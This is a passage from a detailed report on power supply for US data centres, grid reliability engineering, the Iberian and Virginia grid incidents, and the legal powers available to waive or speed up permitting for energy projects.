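Generating power on site instead of waiting in the queue seems to save roughly two or three years. SemiAnalysis finds that developers have mostly requested start dates in 2027 and 2028 for on-site power, while grid connections often slip towards 2030. These dates are only plans, however, and on-site projects can slip too.

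Equipment was the next limit. Large turbines and transformers have backlogs of several years, so a developer who left the queue and ordered a large turbine could wait almost as long. Many instead bought piston engines from companies such as Wärtsilä and Bergen Engines, or fuel cells from Bloom Energy, which produce electricity from gas without burning it. SemiAnalysis says that getting around the turbine shortage proved "far easier than many had feared".

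The shortage therefore made it harder to get a particular machine than to get power. The substitutes, however, use more fuel per unit of electricity than large combined-cycle plants, and a site without a grid connection has to provide its own spare machines or accept more outages. AI companies can afford this because electricity is a small part of what a data centre costs them, while a delay can cost billions in lost revenue. A steelworks or a housing estate could not make the same choice so easily.

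Data centres that rely on the grid also face the equipment shortage. SemiAnalysis describes utilities that promise a data centre 500 megawatts in 2027, then delay it to 2029 because transformers and circuit breakers aren't available. Some of the delay attributed to connection queues is therefore caused by limited equipment supply.

On-site power also leaves some institutional delays in place. Gas generators need air permits, and SemiAnalysis says developers favour Texas for the largest sites partly because permitting is easier there. xAI ran turbines in Memphis before it had an air permit. Many sites also plan to join the grid later, so they will still have to go through the connection queue.

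SemiAnalysis forecasts that annual additions of US data-centre capacity will rise from 21 gigawatts in 2026 to 84 in 2030, and that on-site power will supply well over half of new data centres from 2028. It expects the market for on-site power equipment to pass 50 gigawatts a year by 2029. It expects the grid to add only about 15 gigawatts a year of capacity that operators can rely on at peak times, rising to more than 20 by the end of the decade. The firm sells this research to investors and companies that want to profit from the build-out, and it promotes its own forecasting models in the report, so its figures are better treated as one detailed forecast than as a neutral estimate.

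If the forecast is right, American data centres alone will need on-site generating equipment equal to about half of what BloombergNEF expects the world's gas turbine factories to be able to produce in 2030. Engines and fuel cells would have to make up a large share of that equipment, and their makers would have to expand much faster than the turbine companies plan to.

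## Rules that encode physical limits

Grid connection studies and many construction and fire codes protect against physical hazards, which remain if the requirements are waived. Most of these requirements also include a safety margin that somebody chose and some paperwork that could move faster without adding danger.

### What a grid study calculates

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability rules for the US grid. Its standard *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements* lists the calculations that grid planners must make every year. Studies of new connections use much the same calculations.

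Planners check how much power each line would carry if another line failed. Suppose three identical lines, each able to carry 100 megawatts, run from a region to a city, and a new plant raises the total flow to 210 megawatts.

- With all three lines working, each carries 210 ÷ 3 = 70 megawatts.
- If one line fails, the other two carry 210 ÷ 2 = 105 megawatts each, which is above their limit.
- If one of those then disconnects, the last line has to carry all 210 megawatts.

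The three lines can therefore safely carry 200 megawatts, not 300. Heating rises with the square of the current, so if they were carrying 300 and one failed, each remaining line would produce 2.25 times as much heat. The metal would expand and the line would sag, perhaps into a tree. Protective equipment may disconnect the line before that happens, but its power would then shift to the last line.

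Overloads spread in this way in the Czech Republic on July 4, 2025. *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, reports that a broken wire put a 400-kilovolt line out of service, and generation in part of the system then fell unexpectedly. Within minutes a 220-kilovolt line overloaded and disconnected. The last two links to the area tripped, and it collapsed because it had too little generation of its own. Under the N-1 standard, planners usually make sure that the grid can survive the loss of any single piece of equipment, but this gives much less protection when a second problem follows within minutes.

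The short-circuit calculation tests whether circuit breakers can interrupt a short circuit, or *fault*, which draws a current many times larger than normal. Each new generator adds to that current. If a breaker can interrupt 40,000 amperes and the worst nearby fault would draw 38,000, a plant that adds 3,000 makes the breaker inadequate, even if the lines have spare capacity. When an inadequate breaker opens, the electric arc between its contacts may keep burning. The breaker can then explode, and breakers further away have to stop the current, which blacks out a larger area.

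Planners also check frequency and voltage. Frequency, which is 60 cycles a second in North America and 50 in Europe, shows whether generation matches demand. Generators slow down when a large plant fails and speed up when a lot of demand disappears, and if the change is too great they disconnect to avoid damage. Voltage varies more from place to place. It depends heavily on *reactive power*, which flows back and forth between equipment and the electric and magnetic fields around it without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Coils called shunt reactors and generators with the right controls can absorb it and bring the voltage down.

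Most large generators must also turn in step with one another. During a fault, a generator can't deliver its full power, so it speeds up. If the fault lasts too long, the generator falls out of step and has to disconnect. *Transient Stability in Power System Analysis*, by the engineering firm Commonwealth, describes a 60-megawatt plant in Michigan that needed faults cleared within four cycles, or 67 milliseconds, when normal clearing took six cycles. Faster protective equipment could solve that problem, but waiving the requirement would leave the plant at risk of falling out of step.

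Finally, planners need to know what equipment does during the disturbance. A fault lowers the voltage over a wide area until breakers clear the fault, usually in less than a tenth of a second. Equipment that stays connected *rides through* the dip. If many machines disconnect, a brief local fault causes a sudden loss of supply or demand across a region.

A change to a project may require only some of these calculations. One battery developer in SPP's region wanted to replace 44 inverters, the electronics that connect batteries to the grid, with 33 of another model. In SPP's *Modification Request Impact Study GEN-2023-SR4*, engineers skipped the line-loading calculation because planners had already modelled the site at its full permitted output. They repeated the short-circuit and stability work because inverter models can respond differently to a fault.

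### Data centres in Virginia

On the evening of July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia, and about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand dropped off the grid. According to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, automatic controls tried to switch the line back on three times from each end, a common practice because many faults are temporary. This fault was permanent, so these attempts led to six faults in 82 seconds. Each lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds and cut the local voltage to 25 to 40 per cent of normal.

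Data centres have batteries or flywheels to cover such dips, and many return to grid power almost immediately. But some also had controls that typically moved the whole site to backup power after three dips within a minute and kept it there until somebody switched it back by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours.

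The grid withstood the loss of demand, with frequency peaking at 60.047 cycles a second and voltage at 7 per cent above normal. Operators disconnected some equipment to bring the voltage down. The utility's protection worked correctly throughout, but no NERC standard required data centres to ride through a fault. Planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of large power plants, but not for the loss of this much demand. The three-dip setting was a sensible way to protect each data centre's own equipment, but it became a hazard to the grid when many sites used it at once.

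Larger events followed while the rule was still missing. PJM reports a similar loss of 1,500 megawatts in February 2025 and one of about 3,800 megawatts on July 22, 2026, the largest in its history. In the 2026 event, the loss of the first 2,970 megawatts raised the voltage, which caused more data centres to disconnect. Operators restored the balance between generation and demand to within permitted limits in nine minutes.

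FERC had ordered NERC six days earlier to submit binding standards for large computing sites by the end of 2026. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that the first standards passed their final NERC ballot in October. They would cover sites of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more. PJM doesn't expect NERC's ride-through requirements until 2027. NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026).

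PJM's proposal would require new large computing sites to ride through faults from January 16, 2027, and give existing sites at least a year to comply. PJM (2026) says this would have reduced the effects of the July event. PJM already serves about 10 gigawatts of such demand and forecasts up to 30 gigawatts more by 2030. The grid would need this rule more in a scenario where data centres are built rapidly than it does today.

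### The Iberian blackout

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports losses of 25,638 megawatts of demand in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal. A European panel of 49 experts published its final report in March 2026. The panel found that many interacting causes produced a rapid rise in voltage and a chain of generator disconnections, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*.

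In the half hour before the collapse, operators calmed two episodes of power swinging back and forth across the grid by cutting exports and reconnecting lines. These steps also raised the voltage, according to POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Generators then began to disconnect because the voltage was too high. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) identifies three main losses: 355 megawatts around Granada at 12:32:57, 727 megawatts around Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 megawatts across several provinces just after that. Many of these plants had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage further and set off the next. By 12:33:21 the ordinary lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

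The panel found problems with several rules and practices.

| Rule or practice | Problem | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage control by wind and solar plants | Missing | Plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so they absorbed less when output fell |
| Upper voltage limit | Weak | Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts at times, against 420 in Portugal, but some generators only had to stay connected up to 435 |
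| Voltage support from conventional plants | Weak and not always followed | Plants had to meet a target 75 per cent of the time, with no requirement on speed and no financial penalty, and several fell short |
| Generator protection settings | Not always followed | Some plants disconnected at voltages they should have withstood |
| Switching of shunt reactors | Too slow | Operators switched them by hand, and only about 58 per cent of their capacity was in use at 12:32 |

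Digital Substation reports at least ten disconnections that broke the requirements. Red Eléctrica, Spain's grid operator, denied wrongdoing, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*, and the panel did not assign legal responsibility.

Spain had been preparing a rule on voltage control by wind and solar plants for years before the blackout. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, notes that renewable plants could have helped control the voltage but were not required to. Batlle, Barruso and colleagues (2025) trace the rule's history in *The (Hopefully) Enlightening Blackout in Spain*. A public consultation took place in 2020, Red Eléctrica sent a draft to the regulator in July 2021, and a trial and a second consultation followed. After the blackout, the government urged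 the regulator to approve the rule, which it did within days. In this case institutional delay held back a hazard rule, and a faster procedure would have made the grid safer.

Complying with the existing rules did not prevent the blackout either. Digital Substation reports that the grid met the N-1 standard that morning. The emergency systems also worked as designed, but they were designed mainly for falling frequency. They cut off customers, which does little to stop rising voltage and can make it worse by unloading the lines. The overvoltage in Spain was not even a violation under the official scale for grid incidents. According to the part of the report reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (gruizlegal, 2026), the voltage was more than 10 per cent above its reference level for 16 seconds, while the scale requires more than 30 seconds.

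Three weeks later, North Macedonia had a blackout after operating its grid above a clear limit of 420 kilovolts. ENTSO-E (2026) found that the high voltage had tripped every transformer between the country's 400-kilovolt and 110-kilovolt networks.

### How to split a hazard rule

A hazard rule combines a physical limit, a margin and a process, but proposals to waive one usually treat the whole rule as a single delay. An analyst can separate the three parts in five steps.

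1. Name the failure that the rule prevents and the quantity that causes it, such as the current in a breaker or the weight on a slab. If nobody can name a failure, check the accident history before concluding that the rule is only process.
2. Find the value at which failure begins, from tests or calculations. This part stays the same if the law disappears.
3. Compare that value with the one the rule requires. The difference is the margin. List what it covers, such as uneven materials, measurement errors or a second failure.
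4. List the remaining steps, such as forms, appointments and signatures. For each one, ask whether it could reveal a fault. If it could, it helps to control the hazard, although the wait for it may still be unnecessary.
5. Estimate how much time each part adds to the critical path.

Take a rule about when a crew may remove the props from under a new concrete slab. Suppose the slab needs a strength of 15 megapascals to carry itself and the workers, and the engineer requires 20. The concrete reaches 15 on day 3 and 20 on day 5, but the laboratory report and the inspector's visit take until day 8. Of the eight days, the first three are physically necessary, the next two come from the engineer's margin, and the last three are spent waiting for the report and the inspection.

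A same-day test and inspection would let the crew proceed on day 5 with the full margin. Abolishing the rule would let them proceed on day 3 or earlier. If they proceeded on day 3 without the margin, one cold night could leave the slab too weak to stand, because concrete hardens more slowly in the cold.

The fourth step needs particular care because inspections can look like paperwork. If an inspector checks 500 welds and finds serious faults in 2 per cent of them, cancelling the inspection leaves ten bad welds in the building. Hiring a second inspector might save almost as much time and still catch the faults. In Iberia, routine checks of generator settings could have found plants that would disconnect too early, and the expert panel recommends such checks.

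### Construction and equipment codes

In 1978, part of a cooling tower under construction at Willow Island, West Virginia, collapsed and killed 51 workers. Federal investigators concluded that the builders had loaded concrete that was only about a day old and not yet strong enough. US workplace rules now forbid builders to remove the forms supporting concrete until it has passed a suitable strength test or met conditions in the engineer's plans.

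These rules require a result rather than a set number of days, so a builder who uses a faster-setting mix can proceed sooner without a waiver. Scenario writers should also be careful about treating the 28-day strength test as a required wait. The test mainly checks that the supplier delivered the specified concrete, and builders routinely load slabs well before day 28.

For a pressure vessel, such as a steam drum in a power plant, a simple formula gives the approximate wall thickness at which the steel would break:

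thickness = pressure × radius ÷ breaking strength of the steel

By a simple formula, a vessel with a radius of 1 metre and a pressure of 2 megapascals, about 20 times that of the atmosphere, needs a wall 4 millimetres thick if its steel breaks at 500 megapascals. The widely used code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) applies a safety factor of 3.5 to the breaking strength for ordinary vessels, which raises the thickness to 14 millimetres. The extra 10 millimetres allow for flaws in the steel and welds and for stresses that the formula leaves out.

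Testers then usually fill the finished vessel with water and raise the pressure to at least 1.3 times the rated maximum. They use water because it stores little energy under pressure, so a faulty vessel is more likely to leak than to explode. The test usually takes hours. Waiting for an authorised inspector can take longer, and that wait is the part a government could safely shorten by adding inspectors.

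Battery storage carries the risk of thermal runaway, in which an overheated lithium-ion cell begins to produce its own heat and can release flammable gas. Whether a fire spreads depends on the cells, casing, ventilation and distance to the next unit. NFPA 855, the main American standard for such installations, has used a default limit of 50 kilowatt-hours per group of batteries, with three feet between groups. It allows other layouts if a large-scale fire test supports them. In these tests, technicians force a cell into thermal runaway and see whether fire spreads through its module and cabinet to neighbouring units.

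One set of fire tests can support hundreds of identical battery sites, so testing adds little delay to a build-out that repeats a proven design. A new cell or casing may need new tests. In a scenario where AI improves battery designs every few months, testing could become a frequent delay, although more test facilities would help.

| Rule | Fixed by physics | Chosen as a margin | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
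| Line loading | Temperature at which a line sags too far | Ability to survive one failure, cautious weather assumptions | Waiting for a study group, signing agreements |
| Breaker rating | Current the breaker can interrupt | Spare capacity above the worst expected fault | Data requests, approval of the upgrade |
| Ride-through | Depth and length of the voltage dip | How long equipment must stay connected | Certificates, filing of settings |
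| Concrete loading | Strength needed to carry the load | Extra strength required | Laboratory reports, inspector's visit |
| Pressure vessel | Pressure at which the wall breaks | Safety factor of 3.5 | Inspector's appointment, official stamp |
| Battery spacing | Heat and gas from a burning unit | Extra distance between units | Plan review, fire department sign-off |

### Margins that have outlived their reason

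Engineers often choose a margin to cover something they can't measure well, and the margin may stay in the code after measurement improves. Until 1999 the ASME code used a safety factor of 4 for ordinary vessels. Under that factor, the vessel in the example would have needed a wall 16 millimetres thick, which takes about 14 per cent more steel than today. The code's committee reduced the factor after steel, welding and inspection had improved for decades.

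Old weather assumptions can have a similar effect on power lines. Many line ratings assume a hot day with little wind, but a line can carry more current when the air cools it better. If wind and sunshine stay the same, the safe current is roughly proportional to the square root of the gap between the line's maximum temperature and the air temperature. For a line with a maximum of 100°C, the gap is 60 degrees when the air is at 40°C and 90 degrees at 10°C, so the safe current on the cooler day is about √(90 ÷ 60) ≈ 1.22 times as high.

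On that cooler day, each 100-megawatt line in the earlier example could carry 122 megawatts, so the 105 megawatts that would flow after a failure would be safe. On a 40°C afternoon, the 100-megawatt limit would apply again, and operators would have to cut the flow from 210 megawatts to 200. In 2021, FERC ordered transmission line owners to start adjusting their ratings for air temperature. Sensors that measure wind or line sag can free more capacity, though often not during a heatwave, when demand is high.

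Automatic controls are another way to avoid building equipment. NERC's planning standard lets grid planners use controls that cut a generator's output after a line fails. In the three-line example, cutting 10 megawatts quickly enough would keep both remaining lines within their limits without a fourth line. The grid would then depend on those controls working every time, so somebody has to test them.

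A margin can also become too small as the grid changes. Digital Substation traces Spain's 435-kilovolt limit to a 1998 grid code, written long before the country had much solar power. Before changing an old margin, engineers should find out what uncertainty it was meant to cover and whether that uncertainty has shrunk. A clean safety record is weak evidence that a margin is unnecessary, because the margin may have prevented accidents.

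AI could speed up this work by running thousands of simulated failures and comparing them with sensor readings, but the simulations need to include how the equipment behaves. Operators in Virginia had not anticipated the loss of 1,500 megawatts, and a faster computer would not have predicted it without the data centres' settings for counting voltage dips. NERC advises grid operators to require models of how large electricity users respond to disturbances before connecting those users.

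## Legal powers to suspend review and permitting

No American official can suspend every rule that might delay a power plant or a data centre. Federal law grants narrower powers, mostly written for wars, disasters and shortages. A scenario in which the president suspends permitting has to rely on one of these powers or on a new law.

| Power | Who can use it | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act | President | A declaration; the Act doesn't define an emergency |
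| Emergency environmental review | The federal agency making the decision | The agency's finding that an emergency requires urgent action |
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | Energy Secretary | War, or an emergency such as an electricity shortage |
| Defense Production Act | President, who can delegate it to agencies | A finding that an order or subsidy serves national defence |
| Clean Air Act, section 112(i)(4) | President | A finding that pollution controls are unavailable and that an exemption serves national security |
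| Endangered Species Act, section 7(j) | Defense Secretary, whose finding obliges a committee to act | A finding that national security requires an exemption |
| Border-barrier waiver | Homeland Security Secretary | The secretary's judgement that a waiver is necessary for fast construction |

### The 2025 energy emergency

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets a president declare an emergency by sending Congress a proclamation and naming the laws he intends to use. Kranz (2026), in *One year of Trump’s “Energy Emergency” in Context and in Court*, an analysis from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, notes that the Act requires no specific findings and does not provide for judicial review. A declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Congress can pass a resolution to end it sooner, but the president can veto that resolution, as Trump did twice after declaring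 an emergency at the southern border in 2019.

An emergency declaration makes emergency clauses in other laws available but does not suspend anything by itself. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, has counted 150 such clauses. Many have their own conditions, so anyone checking a scenario needs to know which clause the government used.

On January 20, 2025, President Trump declared a national energy emergency, citing high prices and rising demand from new technology. He told agencies to look for emergency powers that could speed up the leasing, siting and production of energy. The order's definition of energy covers fossil fuels, nuclear, hydropower and geothermal power but not wind, solar or storage, so the order does not help a scenario that depends on vast new solar farms.

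Fifteen states sued in May 2025, arguing that agencies used the energy emergency declaration to cut short reviews under the Clean Water Act, the Endangered Species Act and the law protecting historic sites (Oregon Department of Justice, *Energy Emergency Executive Order*). The government replied that the states lack standing because policy documents alone do not injure them (Mealey's, 2026). Its motion to dismiss is before the court.

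### Emergency environmental reviews

Agencies have long been able to act before finishing a NEPA review when a flood or fire leaves no time for one. The Council on Environmental Quality used to approve "alternative arrangements" in such cases. It withdrew its NEPA regulations in 2025, so agencies now rely on their own procedures. Alternative arrangements suspend the usual timetable or sequence of a review but do not waive other laws.

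Courts have usually accepted the arrangements in an obvious emergency. In 1991 a federal court in Massachusetts refused to stop night flights from an Air Force base during the Gulf War. In 2008 an appeals court doubted that the Navy could treat a judge's limits on sonar training as an emergency. The Supreme Court lifted the limits it was asked to review without settling that question.

Since April 2025, the Interior Department has let developers of projects that meet the energy emergency's definition opt into faster environmental reviews. An environmental assessment takes about 14 days instead of the usual one year, and an impact statement takes about 28 days instead of two years. Interior also announced similar emergency procedures for protected species and historic sites.

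Kranz describes three early cases. The Bureau of Land Management approved the reopening and expansion of the Velvet-Wood uranium mine in Utah 11 days after announcing a fast review. It published no draft, sought no public comment, and gave tribes one week to respond. The assessment lists the tribes' concerns about water contamination but not what the agency did about them. For an oil-loading site in Utah, the bureau published its assessment and its approval on the same day, while describing consultation with tribes as "ongoing". Another Interior Department agency finished an impact statement for the Black Butte coal mine in Wyoming in 28 days.

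Approvals under alternative arrangements are open to legal challenge because Interior's own rule limits these arrangements to actions needed to control the immediate effects of an emergency. Velvet-Wood had been inactive since 1988, and Black Butte's expansion covers more than 9 million tons of coal, which will take time to mine. Kranz considers the legal basis weak. *Blue states sue Interior for bypassing NEPA, ESA* (Clark 2026) reports that the states suing over the energy emergency added Interior to their case in January 2026. A developer who opts in gets a very fast approval but faces a greater risk that a court will later set it aside, and the project still needs any required state permits.

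### Orders to run power plants

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order power plants to run and utilities to make temporary connections. An order that conflicts with an environmental law can last up to 90 days, and the secretary can renew it. A company that breaks an environmental limit because it obeyed the order is not liable. The section doesn't authorise anyone to build a new power plant.

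Governments had mainly used the power for short crises caused by war or extreme weather. In May 2025 the Energy Department used it to stop the planned closure of the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan. By January 2026 similar orders covered coal plants with more than 3.5 gigawatts of capacity, as well as two oil and gas units in Pennsylvania. In early 2026 the department also used emergency powers to move data centres onto backup generation at times of peak demand, according to Allianz.

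In *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled on September 11 against the first Campbell order. It held that the power to issue such orders applies only when a substantial shortfall calls for immediate action by the department rather than the states. Michigan's regulators and the regional grid operator had already approved the plant's closure and found that its replacements would be reliable. The court said that long-term planning for power plants belongs to the states.

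The court's reasoning matters for AI scenarios because the department cited a forecast of rapid growth in data centres when it renewed the Campbell order in August 2025. Under the court's reading, a shortage that planners can foresee years ahead is unlikely to qualify as an emergency unless states and utilities fail to deal with it.

The ruling didn't close the plant. The department asked the full court to rehear the case and issued a seventh order on November 13, as Daly (2026) reports in *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay*. In December the court rejected the department's attempt to overturn the ruling, as Howland (2026) reports in *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision*. The first order had expired in August 2025, more than a year before the judges ruled on it. A government can therefore keep an existing plant open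 for a long time on weak legal authority. Financing a new plant that way would be much harder, because lenders need permission that will last for decades.

The first Campbell order also had a net cost of $53 million, or almost $600,000 a day. By November 2026 the owner said it had spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open (Walton 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*). FERC has rejected consumer groups' argument that customers should not have to pay.

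### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 deals with supply, so unlike a permit waiver, it could help with a turbine or transformer backlog. It lets the government put its own orders, and others it considers necessary for national defence, ahead of a manufacturer's existing contracts. It also lets the government make loans, grants and purchase commitments to expand production. Most of these powers expire unless Congress renews them.

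Priority orders change who gets the next turbine but do not increase the number of turbines. In 1976 an appeals court overturned a jury award to Eastern Air Lines for jets that McDonnell Douglas had delivered late, holding that priority for military orders during the Vietnam War could excuse the delay. The Defense Production Act also protects companies from damages when they break a contract to obey a priority order. Customers who lose their place in the queue to a data centre might therefore have no claim against the manufacturer.

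The subsidies can add factories only if Congress provides the money. In June 2022 President Biden declared transformers essential to national defence, which allowed the government to support their production but provided no funding.

The Act doesn't remove environmental review or give a factory its building permit. A president also can't simply take over a factory when production is too slow. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War, even though he said a strike would endanger the troops.

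### Exemptions from air-pollution rules

The president can exempt an industrial site from federal standards for hazardous air pollutants, such as mercury and ethylene oxide, for up to two years at a time. The law allows this only if the technology needed to meet the standard is unavailable and the exemption is in the interests of national security. No president had used the provision before 2025, according to Just Security.

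The Trump administration invited companies to apply by email. It had approved more than 180 requests by May 2026, according to *Trump Exempted Some of the Nation’s Biggest Polluters From Air Quality Rules* (Olalde, 2026). By October the total was 202 sites in 39 states and Puerto Rico, including chemical plants, copper smelters and coal plants, according to *How Trump Gave the Worst Polluters a Free Pass* (Lipton and Joselow, 2026).

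These exemptions mostly help existing plants avoid or postpone the cost of new equipment. They don't waive the requirement for a New Source Review permit, so a developer who needs one to build a gas plant can't use an exemption to start construction sooner. State pollution rules also still apply.

Environmental groups have challenged the exemptions, including those for 68 coal plants, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Air Alliance Houston v. Trump* lists the case as ongoing. In a related case about chemical plants, the U.S. government's *Government Response Plaintiff Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that the Clean Air Act bars courts from reviewing the president's decision and that courts can't order relief against him. If judges agree, the two conditions will remain in the statute, but people living near the plants will have no obvious way to enforce them.

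### The Endangered Species Committee

Federal agencies must normally consult wildlife officials before approving a project that could harm a protected species. If the project would threaten the species' survival and nobody can find an acceptable alternative, the agency can apply for an exemption from the Endangered Species Committee, a group of senior officials nicknamed the "God Squad". The committee must weigh the project's benefits against those of other options. It had granted only two exemptions, in 1979 and 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026).

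Under a separate clause, the committee "shall grant" an exemption if the Defense Secretary finds it necessary for national security. The government first used this clause in 2026, for oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico. The committee received the secretary's finding on March 13 and voted unanimously for the exemption on March 31.

The secretary acknowledged that drilling had not stopped but wanted to remove the threat that a court would cancel the existing wildlife approval, as Harvard EELP explains. If such a threat is enough to invoke the clause, it could cover many projects that opponents might sue over. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress may want to consider whether the government could use the same approach for water projects or fishing.

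The exemption removes the duty to consult wildlife officials and the ban on approving activity that would threaten a species' survival. Companies also don't violate the Endangered Species Act if covered activities kill or injure protected animals. However, the order in the Federal Register's *Endangered Species Committee* (2026) requires companies to keep following the programme's existing protective measures. Other laws still apply, including the Marine Mammal Protection Act. The exemption covers existing leases and new ones issued through 2029, and lasts as long as the activities do, which can be decades. It therefore gives investors much more certainty than a 90-day power order.

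Courts have not decided whether the exemption is lawful. A Maryland court dismissed an earlier lawsuit over the wildlife approval because the exemption had made it moot (Noe, Petersen and colleagues, 2026, *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge to Key ESA Decision for Oil and Gas*). In November 2026 a judge in Washington dismissed a direct challenge to the exemption because the law sends such cases to appeals courts, according to Mike-DefendAnimals (2026, *Judge Dismisses Gulf Wildlife Exemption Suit, Citing Appeals-Court Jurisdiction*). Other challenges are pending in the Fifth Circuit. One question is whether the Defense Secretary's finding also removes the committee's ordinary application process. The committee believes it does, but the Congressional Research Service finds the statute unclear.

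### The border-barrier waiver

The broadest such power in American law covers walls, fences and roads near the border. A 1996 immigration law, which Congress expanded in 2005, lets the Homeland Security Secretary waive "all legal requirements" whose waiver he or she considers necessary for fast construction. A waiver takes effect when the government publishes it and requires no declared emergency, environmental study or vote. In April 2008 Secretary Michael Chertoff used this power to set aside more than 30 laws along about 470 miles of border.

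Congress also restricted lawsuits against a waiver to constitutional claims filed within 60 days. Only the Supreme Court can hear an appeal of a district court's ruling on those claims. Several groups have argued that Congress gave the secretary too much of its own lawmaking power, but district judges have rejected that argument, and the Supreme Court has declined to take up the cases.

Even this power didn't give the government the land or money it needed to build. Much of the border land in Texas is privately owned, so the government had to buy it or go to court to take it and pay compensation. Trump's 2019 emergency declaration was an attempt to fund a wall that Congress had refused to pay for.

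The law doesn't cover power plants or data centres, but Congress could copy its wording into one that does. The courts' treatment of the border waivers suggests that such a law could survive a legal challenge, although one covering a large part of the economy would give judges a stronger reason to ask whether Congress had handed over too much power.

### Ordinary ways to speed up permits

Governments can also accelerate projects without declaring an emergency or suspending a law. Executive Order 14318, which Trump signed in July 2025, covers AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and related energy equipment. It directs agencies to offer federal land, look for reviews they can simplify and prepare financial support. Agencies must also presume that federal funding below half of a project's cost does not by itself trigger NEPA. The order can't repeal a statute or bind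 a state, and the next president could revoke it.

Categorical exclusions, the short procedure for actions that normally do little harm, are another fast route. In 2023, Congress made it easier for agencies to use one another's exclusions. But an agency would struggle to justify an exclusion for a large new gas plant, and a project with unusual risks may still need a full study. A project with an exclusion also still needs any other required permits.

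Since July 2025, developers have also been able to pay 125 per cent of the expected cost of a review for a shorter deadline of six months for an environmental assessment or one year for an impact statement.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) may affect far more projects than these options. The case concerned an 88-mile railway meant to carry crude oil out of Utah. A lower court had rejected the environmental review partly because it did not adequately cover the extra drilling and refining that the railway could encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent. It told judges to give agencies substantial deference and said that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects. It also said that a faulty review doesn't automatically invalidate an approval. Agencies must still write environmental reviews,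 but they can make them shorter with less risk of losing in court.

In December 2025 the House passed the SPEED Act by 221 votes to 196. The bill would go further by narrowing environmental reviews, shortening the deadline for lawsuits and restricting what judges can do about a faulty study. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so permitting reform needs some support from both parties. Days after the House vote, two senior Democratic senators suspended talks on a wider deal because the administration had halted work on five offshore wind projects. Any bill that hasn't become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to start again.

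### Germany, the European Union and China

In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Germany's parliament passed a narrow waiver, the LNG Acceleration Act, to replace Russian pipeline gas with shipped liquefied natural gas (LNG). The law lists particular terminals and pipelines. It let authorities skip environmental impact assessments for certain projects, including floating terminals, if this would help avert a gas shortage. It also cut the period for inspecting documents to one week and sent lawsuits straight to the Federal Administrative Court. Developers still needed permits, and those permits can't allow the terminals to handle LNG after 2043.

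Later that year, EU governments used an emergency clause in the bloc's treaties to speed up renewable energy. Their regulation limited permitting to three months for most solar panels on buildings. It presumed that renewable projects served an overriding public interest, which made them easier to approve despite some harm to nature. National authorities still handled the permits. The regulation was temporary, but a 2023 directive made similar rules permanent.

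China relies less on waivers because the state controls more of what a project needs. Planning authorities approve major energy projects, and the central government's cabinet approves nuclear plants. The state owns urban land and can requisition rural land, and state companies run the grid and many power plants. Chinese law still requires environmental assessments, so officials can't lawfully skip every review. Concentrated power can also speed up bad decisions. After Beijing let provinces approve coal plants in late 2014, approvals surged, and the central government later had to halt many of the projects.

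### What no federal signature removes

Even if an American president used every power described above, most local rules would still apply. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the build-out, explains that states and local governments control much of the permitting, land use and water that data centres depend on. Federal land is a partial exception because local zoning laws generally don't apply to public infrastructure there. But a data centre on federal land may still need water or power lines from outside it.

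A national zone that waives all red tape would therefore need an act of Congress. The act would have to specify which federal, state and local laws no longer apply, and to which projects. Congress can override state law where the Constitution lets it legislate, but it can't order state officials to issue permits on its behalf. The act would also need to protect finished projects after the waiver ends, or lenders would have to worry that a plant could become illegal before its loan was repaid. For hazard rules, the act would have to specify who checks that the grid connection and the pressure vessels are safe.

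| Obstacle | Why a federal waiver leaves it in place | What a national zone would need |
|---|---|---|
| State and local permits | States and local governments have their own authority over land, water and power plants | An act of Congress that overrides their rules, and federal staff to do any checks that remain |
| Property rights | The Constitution requires the government to pay for land it takes | Power to take land, money to pay for it and a fast way to gain possession |
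| Contracts | Lenders, insurers and suppliers can demand studies or tests that the law no longer requires | Federal loan guarantees or insurance, and money to settle claims when the government breaks its own contracts |
| Private lawsuits | Neighbours can sue over damage under state law, and opponents can bring constitutional claims | Limits on ordinary claims, short deadlines and perhaps a compensation fund; constitutional claims would probably remain |
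| Equipment supply | Some grid equipment takes several years to arrive, whatever the permitting rules | New factories, purchase guarantees and trained crews; priority orders would mainly move other buyers back |

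## How much time waivers have saved

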